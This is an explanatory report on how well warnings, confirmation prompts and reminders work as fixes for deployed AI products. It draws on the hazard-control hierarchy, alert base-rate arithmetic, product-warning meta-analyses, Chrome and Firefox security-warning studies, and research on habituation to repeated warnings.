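# Warnings, Confirmations and Reminders as Fixes for Deployed AI Products

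## What a warning-only fix is and why it is the last resort

Many chatbots display a warning in small print near the text box that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, and readers have trouble telling the two apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes a case in which lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A warning can at best change what a lawyer does before filing, because it does not make the model's citations any more reliable.

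A warning-only fix changes what a product's maker tells or asks its users but leaves the product's underlying behaviour as it was. Makers usually add one after release, when people turn out to misuse the product or trust it too much and the maker cannot or will not rebuild it. A regulator then has to decide whether the fix is good enough, which depends largely on whether the message changes how people act and whether it still does after they have seen it many times.

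The simplest form is a warning that informs the user of a hazard and lets them carry on, like the chatbot's small print. A confirmation prompt is more intrusive because it stops an action until the user approves or rejects it, as when a coding assistant asks for permission before deleting a folder. A reminder repeats a message on a schedule or when some behaviour triggers it, such as a prompt to watch the road or take a break from a long conversation. Reminders need not teach anything new. Smith (2010) studied how a label on a product affects compliance with the warnings in its manual in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, and found support for the idea that the label helps even people who already know of the hazard.

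A hard stop is a block that the user cannot dismiss on their own. It may appear in the same kind of box as a confirmation prompt, but it changes what the product will do, so it is not a warning-only fix.

In AI products, these messages are usually meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output, or leaving a task to it, when the system is wrong or not fit for the task. Ibrahim and colleagues follow earlier researchers in treating overreliance as a behaviour, not an attitude. Somebody who distrusts chatbots but pastes in a wrong answer without reading it has overrelied. A survey in which users agree that chatbots make mistakes is therefore not evidence that a warning reduces overreliance.

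### What "cannot redesign" can mean

Sometimes the flaw is inherent in the technology. No maker has built a language model that never makes mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models also cannot reliably express how uncertain they are, so it is hard to warn only when an answer is doubtful.

In other cases the fault is in hardware that customers already own. A software update cannot add a driver-facing camera to a car built without one. The maker can fit the camera to next year's cars, and perhaps to older ones in a workshop, but until then any software fix can use only the car's existing sensors.

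Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with a copy can keep running it. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot replace the copies people already have. Even a warning is weak in this case, because whoever runs a copy decides whether users see the warning.

Sometimes a redesign is possible but would be expensive, remove a feature or lose customers. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) gives an example from outside AI. Most cars sold in the United States have front seats that recline almost flat, which is dangerous in a moving car because the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's torso. Virtually all manufacturers deal with the hazard by putting a warning in the owner's manual, and studies show that most people are unaware of it. A seat that stops at a safe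 angle appears to be technically and economically feasible. Manufacturers kept the warning because they believe customers want the feature, and because a tired driver can pull over and lie back. But a tired driver could still rest if an interlock prevented the car from setting off with the seat down and the seat from going down with the engine running. That leaves the belief about what customers want as the remaining reason for relying on a warning.

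When a maker says "we cannot redesign it", a regulator should ask which of these situations the maker is in, and whether it means that no improvement is possible or only that it cannot fix the problem completely. For example, a developer who cannot make a chatbot error-free can still have it look up each case citation in a legal database before displaying it.

### The order of hazard control

The standing rule in safety engineering is to design a hazard out if possible, guard against it if not, and warn about what remains. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Laughery and Wogalter illustrate the first step with hair spray, where a nonflammable propellant, if it works as well, removes the fire hazard. Their example of a guard is a punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, so that no finger can be under the piston.

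The measures are ranked by how little they depend on the user. A nonflammable propellant protects even someone who is distracted, in a hurry or unable to read, while a label protects only someone who sees it, understands it and chooses to comply. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, applies the same reasoning to workplaces. Its five levels are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls such as training, and personal protective equipment. According to the guidance, the top three are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction".

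A confirmation prompt belongs near the bottom of the order because, like a warning, it works only if the user pays attention. It halts the action, as a guard does, but a person can clear it with one inattentive click. The two switches on the press, by contrast, protect the operator's fingers whatever the operator is thinking about. A prompt that requires a second person's approval is closer to a guard. Laughery and Wogalter count a doctor's prescription as a guard because the patient cannot obtain the medicine without it.

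The order ranks measures by likely effectiveness, and a maker can use more than one. Laughery and Wogalter discuss a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand that tips over easily. The manual has a warning to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would help more, at little or no extra cost, but a sensible maker would still print the warning.

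CDC notes that elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce into an existing process and are best done at the design stage. This partly explains why warning-only fixes are so common for products already on the market. Under the same guidance, employers must provide protective equipment while better controls are being developed, when other controls cannot reduce the exposure enough, and when nothing else is available. Only the first case is temporary by nature, and a maker who cites it should be able to say what the better control is and when it will be ready. Several legal texts adopt this order of controls in some form.

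### The steps between a warning and an action

The standard account of how warnings work and fail is the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. In this model, a message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) lists the stages inside the receiver: the warning must draw and hold attention, be understood and remembered, fit or change the person's beliefs, and motivate the person. Only then might the person act on it. The process can stop at any stage.

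In a simplified model, people must get through five steps to comply with a warning. Each step's pass rate is the share of people reaching it who get through, so the share who comply is the product of all five rates. The rates below are invented and fairly generous.

| Step | Pass rate at this step | Share of all users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 90% | 90% |
| Read | 80% | 72% |
| Understood | 90% | 65% |
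| Believed | 80% | 52% |
| Acted on | 70% | 36% |

Almost two thirds of users drop out, even though no single step's pass rate looks very low. Making the warning impossible to miss would raise the first step's pass rate to 100%, but still only 40% of users would comply. For nine in ten users to comply, every step would need a pass rate of about 98%.

In an experiment for the master's thesis *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, people used a consumer product with a warning on its label. The experimenter watched whether they followed the warning, then asked whether they had noticed and read it. With every version of the label, fewer people read the warning than noticed it, and fewer still complied. The warning's position and highlighting made no difference to compliance. More people complied when the critical sentence came first, because when it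 followed a superfluous sentence, people stopped reading before they reached it. In the best condition, 37% complied.

Good design can prevent some of the losses. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends four components: a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, the consequences, and an instruction for avoiding them. The wording should be specific ("Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured"), and the warning should appear close to the hazard in time and space. In one study the paper cites, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using, but noticing is only the first row of the table.

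### False alarms and the base rate

Small print is always there, so its maker does not have to decide when to show it. Many AI products instead show a message only when a detector finds something that looks dangerous, which adds an arithmetical problem.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions is hazardous, and that a detector flags 95% of hazardous actions (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are hazardous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or 4,995. The user sees 5,090 alerts, of which 95 point to a real hazard. That share, called alert precision, is about 1.9%.

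In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

precision = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. Catching every hazardous action would raise precision only to 2.0%. Raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 8.7%, and specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for half the alerts to be real. A notice that appears on every use is the limiting case. It covers every hazardous action, but its precision equals the base rate, here 0.1%.

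A user whose agent takes 50 actions a day would see two or three alerts daily, but a real one only about once in three weeks. Dismissing an alert is nearly always the right call, and each harmless dismissal makes the user more likely to dismiss the next one. *Warning* (2026), a paper on warnings that backfire, models this kind of learning. People who decide from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes, so the model predicts that they will choose the warned-against behaviour more often as they gain experience, if the chance of a loss is low. An experiment with risky clicks supported this prediction. The model also predicts that a warning can backfire early by drawing attention to an option that people would otherwise hardly have considered.

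Habituation adds to the problem. Users respond less to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, even if they never reason about false alarms. Later experiments have measured how fast this happens.

### What studies of product warnings found

Warnings can change behaviour, though researchers once doubted it. *Warning Signs* (Pepper, 1989) describes an experiment in which signs changed how office workers used a telephone, a copier, a drinking fountain and a door, although compliance fell sharply when heeding the sign was inconvenient. Pepper's claim that "there is no evidence that warnings have any effect on behavior" was therefore too strong. Pepper also complained that courts favoured warnings because they were cheap.

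*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) is a meta-analysis that pooled 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011) reports that it found warnings increased safe behaviour, although compliance varied a great deal and a few studies showed the opposite effect. A larger meta-analysis by Argo and Main (2004) examined separately the steps from noticing a warning to complying with it. In Andrews's summary, vivid design and placement on the product itself increased attention, while familiarity with the product and how burdensome it was to comply affected compliance, so getting people to notice a warning and getting them to obey it seem to be partly separate problems.

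*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), by Mostafa Purmehdi and three co-authors, is the largest of the three, with 243 effect sizes from 66 papers. The full method is in Purmehdi's *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016). Effects are given as correlations (*r*), where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect one. Across all labels, the effect was .33 on attention and .29 on behaviour, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results differed between two kinds of label. For labels that ask people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol, the effect fell from .32 on attention to .18 on behaviour. For labels that explain how to use a product safely, such as an instruction to wear gloves with a chemical, it was .35 on attention and .39 on behaviour. If two groups are the same size and half of all people comply, an *r* of .39 means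 that about 70% comply in one group and 30% in the other, and an *r* of .18 means 59% and 41%.

So the steady loss from step to step does not always occur. People will follow an easy, concrete instruction that lets them go on with what they were doing. Effects on behaviour also vary widely around the average. The plausible range for any single study ran from −.30 to .88, which includes warnings that backfire and warnings that work very well.

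It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI products, because most of the pooled results concern cigarettes, chemicals and alcohol. "Check this answer" resembles a safe-use instruction, but checking, unlike putting on gloves, can take as long as doing the work unaided. "Take a break" is closer to the labels that ask people to cut down, which had the weaker effect on behaviour. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about repeating a warning. It found no significant effect of exposure frequency (*r* = .12), and Purmehdi notes that the underlying studies tested only very low or very high frequencies and measured them inconsistently.

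## Browser security warnings

Most of the product studies tested printed labels, and someone had to watch each participant to see who complied. Browser makers can count responses to millions of real warnings, because browsers collect usage statistics from users who agree to share them. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers at Google and elsewhere published studies of Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox based on these counts. Google also changed its warnings several times and measured the effects.

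### What each warning means

When someone opens their bank's website, an attacker on the network may try to pose as the bank. To prevent this, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file that vouches for its identity. The browser checks that a trusted organisation stands behind the certificate, that the certificate names the right website and that it has not expired. If any check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows a certificate warning. (Older papers call it an SSL warning, after the encryption protocol.)

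A failed certificate check may mean an attack, but the cause is usually a mistake, such as an expired certificate or a wrong clock on the user's computer. The browser often cannot tell these cases from an attack. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of false alarms at hundreds of millions a month. Nobody knows how many certificate warnings point to real attacks, so their precision is unknown, but it is probably very low.

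Malware and phishing warnings concern the site itself. Chrome and Firefox both check addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's list of sites that spread malicious software or trick visitors into giving away passwords. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, describe the list's false positive rate as negligible. Nearly everyone who clicks through one of these warnings therefore faces a real threat, whereas most people who click through a certificate warning come to no harm. Akhawe and Felt still wanted a clickthrough rate of zero for both types of warning, and wanted browser makers to work separately on reducing false alarms.

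Chrome could stop all users from clicking through its malware warnings by removing the option to proceed. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues explain why Google kept that option. A determined user might turn off Safe Browsing altogether and lose its protection on every other site, or might open the page in a browser that does not block it.

### The laboratory studies

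Early browsers relied largely on passive notices, such as a padlock icon or a coloured toolbar, which people could overlook. An active warning interrupts the task and makes the user choose. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared the two by testing 60 people in Pittsburgh who had been told the study was about online shopping. After each purchase, participants checked their email and found a message, apparently from Amazon or eBay, that led to a fake login page. Almost all of them (97%) fell for at least one of the messages.

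Some participants saw a full, active warning that asked them to choose between leaving and continuing, and 79% of them heeded it. Ten others saw a passive notice in Internet Explorer, a small box with no choices and no recommendation, and only one heeded it. Firefox's active warning worked better than Internet Explorer's. In Akhawe and Felt's summary of the results, nobody who saw the Firefox warning gave away their details, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's. Those two groups had 20 people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between active and passive warnings is too large to put down to chance.

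Certificate warnings did much worse. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed 100 people certificate warnings while they looked up information on websites. On a bank's site, 90% clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% clicked through the more elaborate one in Firefox 3. The rates were slightly higher on a library's site. Lorrie Cranor, who worked on both studies, told SC Magazine that "computer security warnings are not an effective way of addressing computer security".

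The setting may have inflated these numbers. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011, 80% of Firefox users clicked through the warning on the bank's site, but 46% of participants later said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. An earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that people take more care when they have something to lose. Of all participants, 53% clicked through a warning on a banking site, compared with only 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of fake ones supplied by the experimenters.

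### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided the laboratory problem by measuring how often Chrome and Firefox users clicked through warnings during ordinary browsing. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, which is evidence against the belief that people ignore all warnings. The Firefox certificate figure deserves less weight than the others because it is based on 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing a pre-release version, while Chrome's is based on 16.7 million. All the participants had chosen to share their data, so they may differ from other users.

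Part of the difference in malware warnings came from how each browser handled a reputable page that contained something dangerous, such as an advertisement from a listed domain. Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and displayed the rest of the page, which needed no warning once the hazard was gone. Chrome blocked the whole page and showed a warning, but some users probably did not believe that a site they trusted could be harmful.

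Users also seemed to dismiss familiar warnings with little thought. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while it took more than twice as long for 47% of those who left to do so. The most common error was a certificate from an unrecognised issuer. Users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they did it faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But Chrome's warning text named the type of error, so the difference in rates suggests that some users were reading it. In Firefox, which put those details in a later dialog, the type of error had little effect on click-through rates.

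Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt considered more skilled on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against fake login pages.

### How much design can do

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but this may not explain the difference. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required an extra click, and its users still clicked through more often.

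In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned some Chrome users to the normal certificate warning or to one of six alternatives. They ran the experiment for ten days in August 2013 and recorded 130,754 responses. Three alternatives each added a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light to Chrome's warning. The other three copied Firefox's warning, one faithfully, one without its picture of a human figure, and one in Google's corporate style.

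Adding images barely changed clickthrough, which was 67.9% with the normal warning and between 66.5% and 68.9% with the images. With each of the three copies of Firefox's warning, it fell to about 56%. The copies took two clicks to dismiss, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second, so the extra click cannot explain the drop. The real Firefox warning had a third step, a dialog box with technical information, where about 15% of users turned back. Allowing for that dialog, the researchers estimated that design accounted for 12 to 20 points of the 37-percentage-point difference in clickthrough between the browsers. They suspected the text, layout or default button because they had ruled out the other differences.

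Google then redesigned its warning to help users understand the threat or, failing that, to at least keep them away from the site, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The new text was short and free of jargon. It replaced a paragraph about certificate issuers with a statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, "for example, passwords, messages, or credit cards". The layout also pushed users towards safety, which the researchers call opinionated design. A bright blue button took users away from the site, while the link to proceed was plain grey text that appeared only after they clicked "Advanced".

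Google tested the new warning's text and layout separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. Users heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time. Putting the new text in the old layout raised adherence to 32.1%, and adding the new layout, which had a grey background, raised it to 58.3%. A version with a yellow background reached 53.3%, although the team had expected it to do better because yellow signals danger. Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. Around the end of the year it was still 61%.

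The new text hardly improved comprehension. A survey collected 7,537 responses, each answering one question about a mock warning. One question asked what might happen if people ignored the error while checking email, and they could answer that a hacker might read their email, which was correct, or that their computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, about what guessing would produce. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% did, which is below chance, so the old wording had misled people. When the warning concerned a bank's site, only 18% of those who read the new text understood that their bank statements were the data at risk, and 65% thought that everything listed was, including documents on their own computer. Respondents sensibly judged an attack more likely when paying bills than when watching films, but they did so whichever text they saw.

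Google got more people to take the safe action, but most still did not understand the warning. That may be acceptable for a certificate warning, because the safe action is the same whatever the user believes. It would be a poor model for a message meant to help users judge for themselves.

The layout may also have worked partly because the way to proceed was hard to find. Someone who does not realise that "Advanced" leads to the site is effectively blocked. Felt and colleagues knew this and found no complaints about it in Chrome's help centre, but they could not measure how many people gave up in frustration or switched browsers.

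### What the browser remembers

Even with the new design, Chrome users heeded fewer certificate warnings than Firefox users. One reason is that Akhawe and Felt's clickthrough rates exclude warnings that users could not bypass. Chrome showed these when it refused to load some sensitive sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, because their certificates had failed the checks. They made up about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. If users would have heeded them anyway, excluding them overstated how often Chrome users ignored warnings by up to 15 percentage points.

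By default, Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate and never showed the warning for it again, whereas Chrome kept no lasting record. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. That user dismisses one of two warnings in Firefox, a clickthrough rate of 50%, and nine of ten in Chrome, a rate of 90%, despite behaving the same way in both.

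In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to dismiss a warning. They assigned each user to one of six policies, waited three months for stored decisions to start expiring, and then recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. They measured adherence and what they called the regret rate, which is how often people who had dismissed a warning heeded it when it reappeared.

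| How long Chrome remembered a decision | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The longer a browser remembers that someone dismissed a warning, the fewer repeated false alarms they see, but the longer an attacker keeps access if the attack was real. Google chose one week as a compromise and introduced that limit in September 2015. Adherence to the warnings among Chrome users in general was then 72%.

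Weinberger and Felt compare the 19-point spread in adherence between the policies with the 25 points that Google had gained from the complete redesign. The comparison may overstate the benefit of a longer memory, because much of the gain could come simply from showing fewer repeat warnings. Of every 100 warnings under the shortest policy, users heeded 56 and dismissed 44. If a longer memory had suppressed 25 of those 44 as repeats, adherence would have risen to 75% without anyone behaving more cautiously. Weinberger and Felt hope that people will take warnings more seriously when there are fewer false alarms, which is plausible, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the drop in repeats. It does show that an adherence rate means little unless one knows how often the product repeats its warnings.

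### When people trust the site more than the warning

Malware warnings should benefit most from precision because they are nearly always right, yet people still dismissed some of them. Almuhimedi and colleagues suspected that familiarity with the site was the reason. They examined 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014 and split them by whether the site was already in the user's browsing history. People clicked through 13.1% of warnings about new sites and 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before. The daily rate for familiar sites ranged from 16% to 54%.

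In an accompanying survey, participants thought a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so they assumed the warning was a mistake. They did not seem to realise that criminals can break into a reputable site and use it to infect visitors. Many people gave more weight to their good past experience with the site than to a warning about its present condition.

Outside confirmation seems to have made users more likely to heed Chrome's malware warnings in February 2013, when attackers compromised an advertising network and the warnings began to appear on popular sites such as YouTube and ABC News. Clickthrough fell from 15% to 8%, although the familiarity theory implied a sharp rise, and it returned to 15% after those warnings stopped. News outlets had reported the incident and advised people to heed the warning, and social media posts showed that many others were seeing it too. This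 is a single episode with no control group, but it suggests that users who doubt a warning look for a second opinion.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, just after they had responded to a real warning, why they responded as they did. The reasons varied, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. This fits the other field results, in which people misjudged particular situations for particular reasons. One change to the wording is therefore unlikely to stop everyone who still clicks through.

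### Removing false warnings at the source

By 2017 Google was studying the causes of false alarms. Acer and colleagues analysed 361 million certificate error reports that Chrome users had volunteered over a year, and their software identified a cause for 63% of them. About half of the errors with a known cause came from the user's own device or network, whereas earlier research had concentrated on badly configured websites.

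A few causes produced a large share of the warnings. On Windows, wrong computer clocks caused a third of all reports. A clock that is months behind makes a new certificate appear not yet valid. On Android, 36% of reports involved sites that had failed to send an intermediate certificate, which links the site's certificate to an organisation the browser trusts. Other operating systems fetched missing intermediate certificates automatically. Of the 100 websites that caused the most errors, 65 belonged to governments. The researchers found this alarming because it taught people to click through warnings on sites such as tax payment portals.

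Google fixed the Android problem by having Chrome fetch the missing certificates itself, so most affected users no longer saw a warning. Missing certificates fell from 36% to 3% of errors on Android. For wrong clocks, Chrome replaced the certificate warning with a page that named the problem and told the user to correct the time. The page offered no way to click through, so an attacker could not exploit the milder message. Users corrected their clocks in 53% of cases after seeing this page, compared with 3.9% after the general warning. Chrome at first recognised only 68% of clock errors, but it recognised 96% after Google gave it a way to look up the correct time. Acer and colleagues expected these changes, along with two smaller ones for public Wi-Fi login pages and mismatched web addresses, to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings.

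Besides changing the wording, the clock page blocked the site and gave people a task they could complete. That task resembles the safe-use instructions that had the strongest effect on behaviour in Purmehdi's meta-analysis. To write the page, Google also had to find out what was wrong, which the general warning had left to the user.

### Rarity, precision and a safe default

The browser studies are good evidence that warnings can work under similar conditions. The evidence is strongest for a safe default, because Google assigned layouts at random and found a difference of about 26 points between them. Besides a blue button, the default includes blocking the page before the warning appears, so a user who closes the tab or walks away is safe. Leaving is also easy when another site will do.

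The evidence that users heed warnings more when fewer are false is less direct. Firefox users dismissed 7% of malware warnings, which were nearly all correct, and 33% of certificate warnings, most of which were probably false. But the two kinds of warning also differed in wording and in the threat they described. Chrome users also dismissed accurate warnings when they thought they knew a site better than Google did.

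Most Chrome users in 2014 saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and adherence to the new design held steady for more than four months. The user of an AI agent in the earlier base-rate example would see two or three alerts a day. Chrome's figures don't show how people would respond to warnings that frequent, and brain-imaging experiments suggest that attention starts to fall after a single repetition.

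The field data also don't show whether users heeded certificate warnings during real attacks, because the researchers could not separate attacks from false alarms. Better warning design cannot fix this. With an overall adherence rate of 72%, the rate during attacks could still be much higher or lower. For PayPal and the other sites on its strict list, Google did not leave the decision to users, and Chrome gave them no option to proceed.

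## Experiments on how fast people stop heeding repeated warnings

Browser statistics record whether people dismissed a warning, but not how closely they looked at it first, so Akhawe and Felt could only infer warning fatigue from how quickly Chrome users clicked. A group at Brigham Young University (BYU), including Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and Jeffrey Jenkins, tried to measure habituation directly, first in the brain and later in what people did on their phones.

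### What brain scans can show

Habituation is a basic form of learning that biologists have found even in single-celled organisms. An animal that stops reacting to harmless sights and sounds saves its energy for those that matter. In the brain, habituation appears as repetition suppression, in which nerve cells respond less to a picture each time it reappears. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen.

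Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed people security warnings in an fMRI scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply on the second showing and kept falling. The response faded less with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, reported the same advantage in 25 people in a scanner and in 80 people at their own computers, where the team used mouse movements to gauge attention. Four of the group's twelve variations held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or grow as it appeared.

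A weaker brain response to a warning does not mean that the person ignored it. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at security warnings and screenshots of ordinary programs such as Word and Excel, each shown six times. The response fell steadily over the six showings in the visual areas and several others for both kinds of picture, so the effect is not specific to warnings. Tiredness does not seem to explain the decline, because new screenshots still produced a stronger response than pictures on their sixth showing in almost every region. Activity rose in areas associated with mind-wandering.

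Neuroscientists still disagree about the cause. Nerve cells may need time to recover after firing, or the brain may predict what it is about to see and do less work when the prediction is right. If the second explanation is correct, someone could recognise a familiar warning with little effort and still obey it. Kirwan's experiment did not test whether people obeyed warnings, because participants in the scanner only pressed a key to say whether each image was common in their experience.

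In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded from an early brain-scanning study that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. The scans support this explanation for declining attention, but they cannot show why people dismiss warnings they have noticed.

### Five days of repeated warnings

The early scans each covered a single session, so they could not show whether attention recovers after a break. For *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people every day for five days, always at the same time of day. Participants saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. The images included 20 fixed warnings, shown four times each, and 20 polymorphic warnings, each shown in four variations. The rest were screenshots of ordinary software. Participants rated how severe each message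 was, while an eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues gave the full results in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Participants made an average of 9.1 eye fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within each day, they lost about 0.25 fixations with each showing, or 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. Overnight they regained 0.37, about half the loss. At that rate, the average would fall by about 1.6 fixations over four nights, close to the observed fall of 1.75.

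The brain scans also showed partial recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. In the eye-tracking data, overnight recovery shrank as the week went on, but the scans did not confirm this. Fixations fell by about 0.20 per showing for polymorphic warnings, compared with 0.31 for fixed ones. Attention to polymorphic warnings did not recover more overnight, so their advantage came entirely from a slower decline during exposure.

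A day's rest was therefore too short to undo the effect of a day's exposure. Vance and colleagues suggested testing longer breaks and advised software makers to remove routine security alerts. But their participants lay in a noisy scanner and looked at 160 pictures of warnings a day, far more than people see at work. They also never had to decide whether to heed a warning.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

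To test behaviour, the group built an app store for Android phones and told students that it belonged to somebody else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to pick three apps from a list of ten, install them and rank them. Before each installation, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. Some permissions were harmless, such as changing the phone's wallpaper. Four were alarming: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data.

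Vance and colleagues told students not to install any app that asked for one of those four permissions, and the students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The researchers also told students that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They could therefore count each installation of a forbidden app as a failure to heed a warning the student knew how to interpret.

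Of 134 students who started, 102 took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday and 7,248 in total, of which 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while the other 47 saw a polymorphic warning, which changed its appearance every time using 16 designs, half of them animated. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, the rejection rate was 55% with the fixed warning and 76% with the polymorphic one.

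Adherence to the fixed warning fell even though conditions favoured it. About 37% of the warnings pointed to a forbidden permission, whereas less than 2% of alerts were real in the earlier example of an AI agent. Heeding a warning also took little effort, because the student could choose another app from the same list. However, the students were completing an assigned task, and some may have just wanted to finish it.

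### The decline in numbers

The group fitted a logistic model to the results. If a student rejects a forbidden app with probability *p*, the odds of rejection are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model predicts the natural logarithm of those odds. In a simplified version that keeps only the design of the warning and the number of warnings seen so far, *n*, the equations are:

fixed warning: log-odds = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

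polymorphic warning: log-odds = 2.320 − 0.012*n*

Over 15 weekdays, a typical student saw about 71 warnings. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts log-odds *x* to a probability. After 71 warnings, the log-odds for the fixed design are 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, or a probability of 54%. For the polymorphic design, they are 2.320 − 0.852 = 1.468, or 81%.

| Warnings seen | Fixed design | Polymorphic design |
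|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 24 (about one week) | 81% | 88% |
| 47 (about two weeks) | 69% | 85% |
| 71 (about three weeks) | 54% | 81% |

Each fixed warning cuts the odds of adherence by about 2.7%, so the odds halve after roughly 26 warnings. With the polymorphic design, they halve after about 58. The adherence rate for the fixed design falls faster each week, by 8 percentage points in the first, 12 in the second and 15 in the third. A maker who tested a new warning for only a week would see a small part of the decline. The AI agent's user in the earlier example, who sees two or three alerts a day, would reach 71 alerts in about a month.

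The model predicts 54% for the fixed design, very close to the observed 55%, but 81% for the polymorphic design, higher than the observed 76%. Part of that gap arises because the polymorphic equation starts 0.238 higher than the fixed one, although this difference was not statistically significant and both groups started at 87%. If the polymorphic equation started at the fixed equation's value of 2.082, it would predict 77% after 71 warnings.

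The simplified equations also leave out recovery. In the full model, the log-odds of adherence rise by 0.787 when a student sees a forbidden permission after a break of a day or more. For a student who had already seen 71 fixed warnings, this would raise the chance of adherence from 54% to 72%, but only straight after the break. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.414 and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 1.6. As in the scanner, polymorphic warnings did not produce a significantly larger recovery.

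Individual differences are missing too. The full model gives each student a personal starting level. The design, the number of warnings and the breaks together accounted for about 10% of the variation in responses, and adding the differences between students raised this to 35%. A product's average adherence rate can therefore hide many users who nearly always heed its warnings and others who rarely do.

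The fixed design's equation gives 12% adherence at 150 warnings, but three weeks of data aren't enough to show whether adherence would later keep falling or level off.

### Habituation, habit and false alarms

The students who installed forbidden apps suffered no harm. They may have learned from this to ignore the warnings, which Vance and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect, rather than stopped noticing them. The researchers replied that students who saw polymorphic warnings suffered no harm either, yet their adherence stayed much higher.

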